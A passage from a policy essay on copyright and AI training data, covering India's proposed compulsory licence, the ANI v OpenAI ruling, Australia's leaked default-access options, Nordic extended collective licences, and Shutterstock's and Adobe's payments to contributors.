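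The licence would also cover past training, but the lawful-access condition would apply only to future training. The Cyril Shroff Centre objects that a developer that had trained on pirated books could make that training lawful by paying the royalty. The committee suggested leaving past piracy to the courts, but the centre replies that a retroactive licence would oblige judges to find no infringement and so rule out claims like the one that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

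### Why the committee rejected the alternatives

Most technology companies the committee consulted wanted a blanket text and data mining exception, and a few supported one with an opt-out. Every representative of the content industries wanted voluntary licensing. A majority of the committee rejected all three options.

The committee that proposed the licence rejected a blanket exception for AI training because creators would have no way to seek payment when companies trained on their work. It thought this unwise for a country with a large and growing creative sector.

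The committee thought an opt-out would favour big companies, which could bargain by threatening to opt out. Small creators often don't know about opt-outs and can't check whether a developer ignored theirs. Once somebody has copied a work and stripped its metadata, the copy no longer carries the opt-out. The committee also feared that widespread opt-outs would leave developers with less representative data. Lawenda's European survey supports part of this, since popular sites had opted out far more often than small ones.

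The majority objected that voluntary licensing holds back innovation, especially at start-ups, because negotiations are long and transaction costs are high. India has a particular interest in start-ups. By July 2025 its government was offering developers subsidised access to 38,231 AI chips, and it had picked four companies from more than 500 proposals to build Indian models. Start-ups would struggle to match what OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) warns that once one firm gains an advantage from richer data, the market can tip further in its favour.

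Nasscom, India's technology industry association, had members on the committee and dissented. It wanted an exception for both commercial and non-commercial training on lawfully accessed works, with a good-faith safeguard. Rightsholders could opt out through machine-readable notices for open web pages and through contracts for other works. The proposal is close to Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive. It would need no new bureaucracy and would let rightsholders refuse, but it would share the European rule's drawbacks.

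### A worked royalty

The figures in this example are invented, including the royalty rate. A developer with global revenue of $1 billion pays CRCAT a 2 per cent royalty, or $20 million. Administration takes a tenth, leaving $18 million. Half of that goes to the society for text, which divides its $9 million equally among 3 million registered works, at $3 each.

Asha has written two novels and registered both with CRCAT. Ravi has also written two, but he has never heard of CRCAT and has registered neither. The developer trained on all four books, but Asha gets $6 and Ravi gets nothing.

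The table shows what each author would receive if more people registered, or if the royalty applied to an industry with $100 billion in revenue.

| | Asha, one developer ($1 billion) | Asha, whole industry ($100 billion) | Ravi, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million registered works | $6 | $600 | $0 |
| 30 million registered works | $0.60 | $60 | $0 |

The Cyril Shroff Centre predicts that payments would be too small to support creative work. That is plausible if only one developer pays, but much less certain for a royalty on the whole industry's global revenue. If India could collect only from companies that trained there, the first column would give the better estimate. Training on Ravi's books would also not increase what a developer owes, since the percentage is the same whether it trains on one Indian book or all of them.

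### Payment without a record of use

Asha would be paid the same even if the developer had never used her novels. CRCAT would learn about training data from a disclosure form that each developer filed. Intepat describes the form as a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the types, sources and nature of the content, following the standard in the EU's AI Act. The form could help CRCAT divide the money between music, images and text, but it would not identify individual works.

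Each society would then choose between paying equal shares and weighting payments by a work's value, measured by factors such as traffic, awards and licensing history. Neither method depends on whether a model learned from the work, so neither would give developers a financial reason to track individual books, as a fee weighted by tokens would.

The majority accepted this trade-off, writing that an opt-out is largely ineffective unless developers fully disclose their data, and that full disclosure could be highly burdensome and hinder innovation. A flat royalty avoids the burden, but rightsholders still cannot find out what a developer used. The Cyril Shroff Centre thinks even a summary of the training data could be impracticable if developers had to separate protected works from the rest of a dataset.

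The registration database could also improve provenance by giving anyone negotiating a licence a national list of works and claimants, if its entries are accurate.

Accuracy would be hard to achieve. The Indian policy institute Takshashila (2026) argues that CRCAT would handle billions of data points and that checking owners' identities and bank details would be practically impossible. People would also have a financial incentive to register someone else's book, or one poem under several titles. Machine-written stories are a further problem because India has not settled whether AI output can have copyright.

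Registration would also suit some creators better than others. DPIIT cites an estimate that India's informal music industry employs more than 14 million people. Much folk music passes between generations by ear, so many performers would have nothing written to register and no publisher to do it for them. The welfare fund might help them, but it would not show whose songs a model had learned from.

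### When a set price beats bargaining

The economic case for a compulsory licence depends on bargaining being impractical. In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2024) gives three reasons why bargaining may be impractical for large models: developers use too many works to negotiate over each one, it is hard to tell how much any work improves a model, and developers and copyright holders each know things the other does not.

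In Gans's model, many creators choose how much to invest in the quality of their work, and one AI company chooses how much to invest in its product. Training on the works makes the AI cheaper to improve, but it also lets some users get a substitute instead of buying the original. The average probability of this substitution is *h*, and *γ* measures how much the works reduce training costs.

If copyright blocks all use, creators produce work of quality 0.25 and the AI has quality 1, in the units of Gans's worked example. If the company can use everything free, creators lose sales and their quality falls to 0.25 × (1 − *h*), while the AI's quality rises to 1 + 0.25*γ*(1 − *h*). Free use produces more total benefit when

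*γ* > *h*² / (2(1 − *h*)).

*γ* has to exceed only 0.025 if the AI substitutes for the original 20 per cent of the time, but 1.6 if it does so 80 per cent of the time. The case for free training is therefore much stronger for works that chatbots rarely replace than for those they often do.

Gans then tests a rule that lets the company train on everything but makes it compensate creators whose losses turn out to exceed a threshold. With the threshold at zero, creators invest as much as they would under full copyright, and the AI's quality reaches 1 + 0.25*γ*, higher than under the other two rules. The company must be able to afford the compensation, and Gans acknowledges that calculating it may be costly. He compares the payment to a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity causes.

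India's plan also allows all use and requires payment later, but the amount depends on the developer's revenue instead of the harm. Gans does not model this. Adding a 2 per cent revenue royalty to his equations lowers the AI's quality by 2 per cent compared with free use, if the quality of the original works stays the same. Equal payments to creators would not raise the quality of their work, because a better novel would earn the same $3 as a careless one. Payments weighted by value would restore some of the incentive to produce better work. The model has a fixed number of creators, so it leaves out anyone who keeps writing only because of the royalty. It also measures total benefit and does not assess whether creators are treated fairly.

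Gans found instead that copyright protection did better than none for small models, whose developers can negotiate with content owners. He also notes that bargaining may be possible for retrieval, where the system uses identifiable documents. A set price therefore makes most sense for the millions of blogs, reviews and forum posts in pretraining data and least sense for a newspaper group with a legal department, but the Indian proposal would treat them alike.

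### Private deals and treaty limits

Large rightsholders would lose the most from a set price. A developer that could train on every book for 2 per cent of its revenue would have no reason to pay for individual titles under deals like the HarperCollins offer. Publishers could still sell clean files and live news, which the licence would not supply. Compass Lexecon (2025), in a paper commissioned by the record industry's international body, argues that voluntary deals protect investment in new work and help developers build better models. The industry body has an interest in that conclusion, but record companies are also among the rightsholders best able to negotiate.

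The licence would also make the rate-setting committee's job harder, because it would remove most of the reason to sign private deals, which are the best evidence of what training rights are worth. Takshashila doubts that anyone could establish a fair rate for the value of Indian data within a model's whole training set. Banerjee (2026) warns in *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, written for the consumer group CUTS International, that fixing the scheme this early could rule out solutions the market might develop.

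Other researchers have reached the same conclusion as the Indian majority. A study for the European Parliament judged statutory licensing, with royalties set by regulators, to be the best option, according to MLex's *Statutory licensing system best for AI–copyright balance, EU Parliament study says*. A report quoted by PYMNTS, a payments news site, says opt-outs "shrink access without restoring incentives for fresh data". PYMNTS also describes rightsholders' main complaints. Many artists object to training at any price, and music owners already under statutory licences say the rates stop them from earning full market value.

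International law may restrict the licence India can impose. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, lets countries permit copying without the author's consent only in special cases, and only if the copying does not conflict with normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Payment makes the harm easier to justify. But a licence covering all works and all commercial developers is hard to describe as a special case, and every private deal strengthens the argument that selling training rights is now a normal way to exploit a work. Berne also forbids countries from making the enjoyment of copyright depend on formalities. A foreign novelist whose books earned nothing because she had not registered them in India could argue that the registration requirement is such a formality.

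Wolters Kluwer objects more broadly that a statutory licence risks reducing an author's freedom to a claim for money. It contrasts this with mandatory collective management, under which a collecting society handles the rights but can still refuse a licence. A society with that power could bargain over price and the records developers keep, but CRCAT could not because developers would already have permission.

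### What developers would get

No major country has tried a compulsory licence for AI training, so the effects of India's proposal on data can only be predicted. The licence would give developers the widest permission of any paid regime, covering casual writing, books whose copyright owners have disappeared, and large newspapers that might otherwise opt out. This access could matter most for Indian languages with little text online, much as newspapers mattered for Norwegian in the Mímir experiment. The committee expects the licence to reduce bias and hallucinations, but it would do so only if developers used the additional works and the text was reliable.

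Start-ups would benefit most from the terms, since they would get the same rights as the largest companies and pay a fee based on revenue, as in Yahoo's collective licence. The Cyril Shroff Centre points out that AI companies with high costs might therefore owe royalties while losing money. A minimum threshold would solve this problem for the smallest firms.

Developers would have to collect the works themselves, because the licence would give them permission to use the works but not copies of them. A publisher that delivered clean text with authors and dates would earn no more than one that did nothing, so few would have a reason to help. The resulting data would have the usual defects of a web crawl. By contrast, India's own data platform, AIKosh, provides datasets and lets contributors control who downloads them. It offered 1,400 datasets by July 2025.

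Rightsholders who objected to training could still restrict access to their work. The Cyril Shroff Centre expects more paywalls and restrictive licences, which would leave less for human readers too. Publishers may be increasingly tempted to restrict access because they are losing income from visitors sent by other sites (Fagan, 2026). Most small sites would probably stay open because they need readers. If so, developers would have permission to train on all professional journalism but access to a shrinking share of it. The centre suggests adding an opt-out to the compulsory licence. It thinks developers would lose less data this way than with an opt-out from a free exception, because rightsholders who opted out would give up royalties.

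Developers could also avoid the royalty by training abroad. India's Copyright Act applies only within the country, so a company could copy the works on foreign servers and sell the model in India. A royalty on global revenue would make this more attractive. The scheme might then collect mostly from Indian start-ups, which the committee most wanted to help. The centre adds that some developers might leave out Indian works to avoid the charge, which would make their models worse at Indian subjects and increase the bias the committee hoped to reduce.

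### ANI v OpenAI

Indian courts are now considering whether developers in India need a licence at all. Asian News International (ANI), a news agency, was the first Indian media company to sue OpenAI for copyright infringement. It asked the Delhi High Court to stop OpenAI from using its articles while the case continued, but Justice Amit Bansal refused on 24 July 2026. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the ruling the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright.

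Bansal held that training fell under section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act, which allows fair dealing for private or personal use, including research. According to Srivastava in *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*, Bansal reasoned that OpenAI used the collected data privately and did not give the public access to it. He also found that the answers ChatGPT produced by retrieving articles were not substantially similar to ANI's originals, and that ANI had not shown that the model reproduced memorised text.

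The judge also thought an injunction would harm the development of Indian models and millions of ChatGPT users, many of whom pay nothing. According to Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the judge called it "economically unviable" to develop a language model if training required licences from multiple sources. The committee had worried about the same cost but proposed a single licence with a royalty, while the court let training go ahead without payment.

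The ruling is interim and depends on the facts of ANI's case, so a later court could still require licences for other kinds of training. But the ruling already changes the bargaining position. Publishers opposed the committee's licence because it would take away their right to refuse. If training is fair dealing, they already lack that right, and the licence would bring them a royalty. Developers would then be paying for something they can already do for free. The Cyril Shroff Centre had anticipated this, and argued that the law would have to create a duty to pay even where fair dealing applies, or limit the duty to training that falls outside it.

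The centre thinks fair dealing would be unlikely to protect companies that compile datasets for sale, because they distribute copies for profit. Start-ups that buy data could then face costs that large companies avoid by running their own crawlers.

ANI has appealed, arguing that Indian law provides for fair dealing, not fair use (Business Standard, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, 2026). Fair dealing covers only the purposes listed in the Act, whereas American judges can apply fair use to any purpose. The High Court issued notice on the appeal on 15 September 2026 (Thapliyal, *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal*, 2026).

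The committee has stalled. Its second paper is supposed to settle whether AI-generated works can have copyright, which would help decide whether their makers could claim royalties. In December 2025 DPIIT expected that paper in about two months, after which the government was likely to ask Parliament to amend the Copyright Act. *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (Hindustan Times, 4 October 2026) reported that the paper was still not ready.

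## Australia's 2026 proposals for default access

The Australian government has consulted on two options that would let developers train on any work unless its owner had taken steps to protect it. India's committee, by contrast, proposed a licence that no rightsholder could refuse. The public learned of the Australian options through a leak, eleven months after the government had ruled out something very similar.

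### From a ruled-out exception to a leaked document

In October 2025 the government rejected calls from some technology companies for a text and data mining exception, which the Attorney-General's Department said would have let developers use Australian works for free and without permission. The department turned instead to a standing advisory group of technology companies, creators, collecting societies, media organisations and academics (see *Copyright and AI* by the law firm MinterEllison for the group's role). According to LexBlog, the government asked about three options: leaving licences to the market, a compulsory licence like the one Australian schools and libraries use, or a scheme run by collecting societies. *Watchdog backs copyright licensing for Australian AI* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, preferred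 to monitor the licensing market.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further on 15 July 2026. He promised that artists would control the use of their work in AI, including its price, and called anything less "theft", according to the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative-industry groups. Bell (2026), a Melbourne lawyer, understood the plan as an express ban on training without authorisation. But the consultation on licensing continued. Industry minister Tim Ayres called the dispute between developers and creators a "stalemate" that needed government leadership, according to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*.

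On 15 September the independent senator David Pocock tabled screenshots of a consultation document called "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes its two options:

- A developer that had made financial deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material that was not digitally protected.
- Developers would sign deals with rightsholders' organisations and collecting societies, which would also license the work of non-members in the same industry.

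Under both proposals, creators who wanted to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work. Michaelia Cash, the opposition's legal spokeswoman, called the plan a data mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". The government said it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation.

Both houses of parliament set up a committee on AI in August, and it reported on 24 November. In Recommendation 31, the committee asked the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to collect payment from companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for those that do not comply. It also recommended transparency about training data. Karnika Bansal points out in *AI is learning from creators’ work* (2026) that the committee did not explain how the payments would work. In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026),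 APRA AMCOS, the main Australian collecting society for music, welcomed the finding that creators must keep control, while Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) presented the report as opposition backing for a change in the law.

As of early December 2026, the government was still consulting and expected to publish draft legislation in early 2027. Shine Lawyers, a compensation law firm, is investigating a class action against developers including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Karnika Bansal notes that the plaintiffs would argue that training should not have happened without consent, whereas a payment scheme would let it go ahead for a price. A new law could weaken the case if it also covered past training, as India's proposed licence would.

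### How many deals are enough?

No published account of the first option specifies how many deals a developer would need or whether the government would count contracts, money or market share. The choice of measure would determine who gains bargaining power.

If Australia had 50 sizeable rights companies and the threshold for default access were 20 deals, a developer could turn away any company that asked for too much and go to another. A company left out would earn nothing from work it had not protected, so each would have a reason to sign early and accept a low price. The developer would pay 20 companies and also get permission to use everyone else's unprotected work. If the threshold were instead 60 per cent of the market, developers could hardly avoid the biggest groups, which could then charge more. Independent writers and illustrators would have no bargaining power in either case.

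Australia has already used the threat of arbitration to get companies to sign deals. The News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 lets a minister force a digital platform into arbitration with news publishers, after considering whether the platform has contributed enough through its own agreements. Google and Meta avoided arbitration by signing deals, and Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026) puts the payments at A$1 billion. In 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals. An AI threshold would have the same problem, but worse, because a developer that let its contracts lapse would keep a model trained on everybody's work.

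### What "digitally protected" could mean

The government could accept a line in robots.txt, a paywall or an entry in a register as protection. The choice matters most to creators who publish on other people's sites. A band whose songs are on streaming services, for example, could not edit those sites' robots.txt files, so it would need a register.

Most works would probably remain unprotected whichever method the government chose. Only 1.3 per cent of websites in the European survey described earlier had opted out. In a letter published by the News/Media Alliance (2026), dozens of publishing, music and photography groups from around the world called registries burdensome and robots.txt unworkable. Some artists in Albanese's Sydney constituency have also raised concerns about the opt-outs, according to EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026).

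Under the leaked options, a technical lock would be the only way for creators to refuse, so they would have a new reason to put work out of the public's reach. By contrast, the licence that Australian schools pay for lets teachers copy any content from any source, even if they have to get around a lock to reach it, according to the Copyright Agency (2025), the collecting society for text and images. Teachers do not have to check the terms of each work.

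Morrow (2026) warns in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay* that much First Nations cultural knowledge falls outside copyright. Some communities would therefore have no right to opt their knowledge out. If a visiting researcher recorded an elder telling a traditional story, the researcher may own the copyright in the recording and the community may own nothing. The researcher could then opt the recording out or leave it open without asking the community.

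### Extended collective licences in the Nordic countries

The second option is an extended collective licence, which Nordic countries have used since the early 1960s. They introduced it for radio, because a broadcaster could not find the owner of every song and poem before going on air. A collecting society and the user negotiate the licence, and either can walk away. If they reach an agreement, the law extends it to rightsholders who are not members of the society, foreign as well as local, and the society must treat them like members when it pays out the money. In most fields, non-members can opt out by notifying the society or the user.

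The National Library of Norway used such a licence to put Norwegian books that were still in copyright online for readers in Norway, and rightsholders can withdraw their titles. Its newspaper contract with Kopinor applies the same method to AI training. The Digital Creators Coalition exaggerates when it says Australia stands "virtually alone" in considering such measures. The newspaper contract is much narrower, though, because it lets one public library train on older newspapers, while the Australian options would cover commercial developers training on almost anything.

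The Australian version also differs from Nordic practice in how authors opt out. A Norwegian author can opt out by letter and keep her work available to readers. A requirement to protect the work digitally would be harder to meet.

It is less clear who would be paid for a non-member's work. Information Age describes licences from collecting societies, but Australasian Lawyer says the alternative to making a minimum number of deals would be for AI companies to contribute to a central fund for creators. A society has to try to find the owners of particular works, whereas a fund could spend the money on grants without identifying them. The Digital Creators Coalition argues that a fund reserved for Australians would break the country's trade agreement with the United States, which requires Australia to treat American rightsholders no worse than its own.

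Even a well-run society has mixed incentives, because its members can gain when it fails to find non-members who are owed money. Suppose it divides A$10 million equally among 100,000 works, or A$100 each, and 40,000 of the works belong to non-members. If it finds the owners of only 10,000 of those, A$3 million is left over, and sharing that among the members would raise their payment to A$150 a work. Rules on unclaimed money therefore matter as much as the right to equal treatment. The law could require the society to hold the money for several years, publish a list of missing owners, and then spend what remains on something other than its members' payments.

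### Spain's withdrawn decree

The closest precedent for using an extended licence to cover commercial AI is a draft decree that Spain's culture ministry published in November 2024. It would have allowed collecting societies to license works in bulk for training general-purpose models, including works by non-members, who could have opted out. EU law already permits extended licences if the society is representative, treats everyone equally and publicises the right to opt out.

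The ministry withdrew the draft early in 2025 because it had failed to win over the creators it was supposed to help. Many objected that the decree would presume their consent to a use they opposed, and that societies might sell permission cheaply on behalf of people who had never given them a mandate. The decree would have given Spanish creators a chance of payment, which the EU's existing opt-out does not provide. Australian creators have more to lose, because the government has told them that developers currently need their permission.

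### Data centres as a bargaining chip

Developers could avoid Australian copyright law by training abroad, as they could India's proposed royalty, and much of the world's AI training already takes place in the United States. Australian law therefore has little effect on whether the largest developers train on Australian work, but it strongly affects whether they do so in Australia.

The government expects AI to attract about A$150 billion in data-centre investment over the next decade, which gives AI companies something to offer. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, reportedly said the company "isn't ready" to discuss training in Australia until the government resolves the copyright problem. Dean Ormston, the chief executive of APRA AMCOS, replied that developers were using their scale to pressure governments into "extinguishing an obligation to pay, one country at a time". Pocock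 had alleged in June that ministers were considering copyright concessions in return for investment. Ayres called this "reckless speculation" and the attorney-general's office denied any plan to weaken the law, according to The Point's *‘A tax haven for cultural content’* (2026).

The threat to invest elsewhere is only partly convincing. OpenAI signed up for an Australian data centre in 2025, and Anthropic agreed in 2026 to lease part of a proposed A$32 billion complex in Queensland, although the law had not changed. Anthropic is expected to use its share to run Claude rather than train it. Companies have reasons to run models near their customers whatever the copyright rules, but they can train them almost anywhere with cheap power, so the threat is credible for investment in training. Creators have no comparable investment to offer ministers, which helps to explain why the government reopened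 a question it had twice decided in their favour.

### Can developers negotiate instead?

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that reaching an agreement with every creator would be impractical. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing the idea under discussion as "some sort of conditional approval", close to a statutory authorisation. Under such an approval, training would be lawful for a company that met certain conditions.

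Rod Sims, who led Australia's competition regulator when it designed the news code, rejects the argument. He says AI companies would deal with far fewer suppliers than the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths do. He wants the government to leave the matter to negotiation or the courts, and warns that weaker rules could make Australia a "tax haven" for AI companies. He also thinks overseas rightsholders could challenge the proposals under the constitution, which requires the federal government to provide "just terms" when it acquires property.

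Sims is right about organised industries. A developer could license a very large catalogue of songs through APRA AMCOS, yet the society told the committee in its submission that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in Australia in four years. Sims's comparison fails for the scattered casual writing that large models also use. He also claims that AI companies want from Australia what they cannot get in the United States. American rulings that training on books was fair use cast doubt on this, although the law there is far from settled.

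In November the government was reportedly considering an exemption for music from any new rule. This would have made economic sense, since music is among the easiest kinds of work to license collectively. It would also have removed some of the rule's best-organised opponents, leaving writers and illustrators to oppose it without them. The music industry rejected the idea, and Pocock called it a "divide and conquer strategy".

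The creators' groups want Australia to keep its current law. The Digital Creators Coalition argues that default access would end the market for voluntary licences. That goes too far, because publishers could still sell live news and clean files, as they could under India's plan. The coalition's argument that models need authentic content "whose provenance is known and understood" is stronger, because a developer that no longer needs permission has less reason to record where a work came from. The coalition also quotes Nasscom, the Indian technology association, in support of leaving licensing to the market. But Nasscom itself proposed a text and data mining exception with an opt-out, which the coalition opposes.

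The University of New South Wales (UNSW) has proposed a middle course called Copyright Plus. *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (UNSW, 2026) describes it as a way to improve creators' position "without turning back the clock on AI".

### Coverage, records and small developers

The first option would cover more works because it would open every unprotected work to a qualifying developer, including the casual writing that collecting societies do not represent. The second would reach only fields with a representative society, so it could work well for songs and books but poorly for product reviews. Under either option, large publishers' works are the most likely to drop out, because these publishers have the staff to protect them. Neither option would require anyone to deliver files, so developers would still rely on crawling for most of the text.

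The first option would be worse for provenance. A developer would need evidence of its deals, and perhaps of which works were protected on the day it copied them, but no payment would depend on what it had trained on. The committee's call for transparency about training data would therefore matter more under this option. A collecting society needs at least a list of the licensed works to pay their owners, and could ask for one in the contract, as Kopinor did in Norway.

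The two options would also affect small and large developers in opposite ways. In the example below, the first option requires 20 deals at A$500,000 each, and the second charges a royalty of 2 per cent of revenue. All the figures are invented.

| Developer's annual revenue | Cost of 20 deals | Share of revenue | Cost of a 2% royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$5 billion | A$10 million | 0.2% | A$100 million |
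| A$5 million | A$10 million | 200% | A$100,000 |

The large company would save A$90 million by choosing the deals, while the start-up could not afford them. Publishers might offer the start-up lower prices, but it would still have to negotiate 20 contracts before it could use any unprotected blogs. A collecting society could also choose a flat fee, which would remove the second option's advantage.

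The government could make the first option fairer by requiring smaller companies to sign fewer deals, or by accepting a single agreement with a collecting society. But rightsholders outside that society would still be unpaid unless the law gave them a share of the fee.

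## Image and music generators trained on licensed catalogues

Under the Australian proposals, a developer would have to sign deals with rights companies before training on anyone else's work. A stock-picture library has an advantage because photographers have already uploaded their pictures and accepted its terms. Shutterstock sells its contributors' work to AI developers as training data, and Adobe trains its own image generator, Firefly, on Adobe Stock pictures. Record labels began moving towards similar arrangements in late 2025, when they settled lawsuits against AI music companies with licensing deals.

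### Shutterstock's Contributor Fund

Shutterstock started selling datasets in 2021. Each dataset groups pictures, videos, 3D models or music by theme, with keywords, descriptions and sometimes locations, and buyers may use it only for training. According to the October 2024 version of its help page, Shutterstock gives contributors an average of 20 per cent of what buyers pay. It divides that money in proportion to the volume of content each contributor had in the datasets, so a picture earns about the same regardless of how much the model learned from it.

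If a developer paid $1 million for 10 million pictures, contributors would share $200,000, or two cents a picture, and a photographer with 5,000 pictures in the dataset would get $100. Early payments seem to have been lower. The photographer Robert Kneschke, who sued LAION in Hamburg, collected figures from contributors and found a median of $0.0069 per image, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023).

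Shutterstock contributors have been able to opt out since January 2023, but only from future datasets. By then, the company had announced partnerships with OpenAI and LG. It relied on a clause in its contributor terms that lets it develop new features and products. Few photographers are likely to have read that clause as permission to train an image generator.

Shutterstock's records are good by the standards of AI training data. The company keeps an internal database of every item in every dataset because it needs one to pay contributors. But it never tells buyers who the contributors are, and it doesn't show contributors which datasets their pictures went into. A developer that wanted to ask a photographer about a mislabelled picture would have to go through Shutterstock.

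Shutterstock leaves its premium collections out of its training datasets, and since June 2023 it has accepted some files for training that it would reject for its ordinary marketplace. Accepting them can be sensible, since a system that helps a car recognise pedestrians needs dull and badly lit pictures as well as attractive ones.

### Adobe's Firefly bonus

Adobe pays contributors a bonus once a year. According to its September 2026 guidance, the bonus depends on the pictures and videos Adobe considered for training over the previous 12 months and on how many licences for those items were sold in the same period. Adobe sets the amount at its discretion and does not publish a rate. RedShark News looked through user forums after the third bonus and found no reported payment higher than about $400 for 10,000 photographs, or four cents each.

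Paying contributors by sales rewards pictures that people want to buy, which are not necessarily the ones that teach a model something. A photographer with the only clear images of a rare orchid might sell two licences a year and receive almost nothing, while the thousandth picture of an office handshake could earn more, even though the model could not have learned the orchid from anyone else's work.

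Adobe says that its existing terms already allow it to train on contributors' work, so anyone who objects has to stop selling through Adobe Stock. The bonus Adobe pays is therefore closer to a gift than a price, because contributors can't withhold a picture until the offer improves, as they could in a normal sale.

### AI-generated pictures in a licensed library

Adobe promoted Firefly as a "commercially safe" alternative to generators such as Midjourney, which were trained on images scraped from the web. In April 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* reported that Adobe had trained Firefly partly on images made by those rivals. These images made up about 5 per cent of Firefly's training data, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*.

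Adobe Stock accepts AI-generated pictures, and people had uploaded many of them. Adobe did not exclude these when it trained its image generator on the library. A spokesperson said that moderators check every upload for copyrighted material, trademarks, recognisable characters and artists' names. Moderators can spot Mickey Mouse in an AI-generated picture, but they cannot tell which photographs the generator that made it was trained on.

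The licence therefore gives Adobe permission only from the person who typed the prompt, and the photographers whose work Midjourney had scraped were never asked. This resembles the licence laundering that the Common Pile team tried to avoid by excluding machine-written text. Midjourney's terms also prohibit using its images to train other models. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, thought that the images probably did not make Firefly less safe for its customers, but that they undermined Adobe's claim to be different from its competitors, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024).

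Adobe kept the policy. Five months after the report, Adobe (2024) said that year's bonus would count AI-generated content it had used for training, and the 2026 bonus also counts it. Someone who uploads Midjourney images can therefore be paid for training data, while the people whose work Midjourney was trained on are not paid.

Kneschke counted 8.5 million AI images on Adobe Stock in May 2023, about 2.5 per cent of the library. By April 2025 he counted 313 million, against 342 million other items, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). Adobe disputes that AI images make up almost half of the library. In May 2025 it introduced upload limits after contributors complained of long waits and mass rejections of images as too similar to those already in the library.

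Adobe asks uploaders to label AI-generated work, so it could exclude or down-weight that work in training, which a developer crawling the open web could not do in the same way. The labels depend on uploaders' honesty, though, and an uploader can sell a realistic AI-generated image as a photograph.

### How payment can cost a creator her sales

Both companies sell their contributors' pictures and let customers generate new ones on the same site. Luo and colleagues built a model in which paying contributors for training makes their displacement by generated pictures worse, although the contributors end up with more money.

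Buyers in the model have tastes spread evenly along a line, with a weaker creator at one end and a stronger creator at the other. A buyer values a picture less the further it is from their taste. The platform sets one price for both creators' pictures and another for AI images. Each creator pays a cost to stay on the platform and, in the example below, gets 30 per cent of her own sales. If she leaves, she takes her data with her.

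An AI trained on both creators can match any taste, and its quality is the average of theirs. An AI trained on only one creator serves buyers whose tastes are far from her style no better than she does, so the platform can't profit by selling its pictures alongside hers. The platform therefore wants to keep both creators.

The table scales the paper's example up to 1,000 buyers. A picture that fits a buyer's taste exactly is worth $40 if the weaker creator made it, $70 if the stronger one did, and $55 if the AI did. Staying on the platform costs the weaker creator $516.

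| | Before AI | AI, no payment for training | AI, with payment for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
| Stronger creator's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |
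| Platform's income | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |
| Buyers' gain (value minus price) | $9,813 | $6,209 | $281 |

In the middle column, the weaker creator earns money only by selling pictures. The platform keeps the price of creators' work down to $35.10 so that she sells 49 pictures, which earns her exactly the $516 she needs to stay. If it charged any more, she would leave and the AI would lose her data.

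In the last column, the platform shares 30 per cent of its AI revenue equally between the two creators. The weaker creator's half is far more than $516, so she will stay whatever happens to her sales, and the platform no longer has a reason to protect them. It raises the price of creators' pictures to $62.50, which is more than hers are worth to anybody. Her customers switch to the AI, although it is no better or cheaper than before, and she now supplies training data but sells no pictures.

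If the platform divided the money by quality, the weaker creator's payment would fall to $5,550, and everyone's sales would stay the same. If the AI improved enough to match the stronger creator's quality, it would take the whole market, leaving both creators with only data payments.

The platform in this example earns about $4,000 less when it pays creators for training data, so it would pay only if the law required it. If staying on the platform cost creators more, the platform might pay voluntarily, because keeping the weaker creator through sales alone would mean cutting prices further.

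How far these results apply to a real library depends mostly on the assumption that losing a creator damages the AI. The model has only two creators, so each is indispensable. Adobe Stock has hundreds of millions of items, and one photographer's departure would make no measurable difference to Firefly, so Adobe has little reason to hold down prices for her sake even if it pays her nothing. The model fits better where a few suppliers matter a great deal, or where many creators might leave together. Luo and colleagues also point out that a platform with permanent rights to old uploads has less to fear from creators leaving. Their model also holds the quality of creators' work fixed, so it cannot show whether people would keep making new pictures for a data payment alone.

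The payments in the model are also much more generous than the real ones. A creator who loses her sales can do well on 15 per cent of all AI revenue, but not on four cents a picture. In March 2026 Adobe (2026) told investors that its traditional stock business had declined more steeply than it expected, and described its customers as choosing between stock and generative AI. Adobe was paying the bonus throughout, but so many other things changed at once that the decline is weak evidence about whether payment contributed to it.

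### Contributors who were not asked

Luo and colleagues leave open how training affects the supply of new work. An earlier study of Unsplash, where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free, gives some evidence. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash released 25,000 of its images as a dataset for AI work, including commercial uses. Contributors were not paid and could not opt out.

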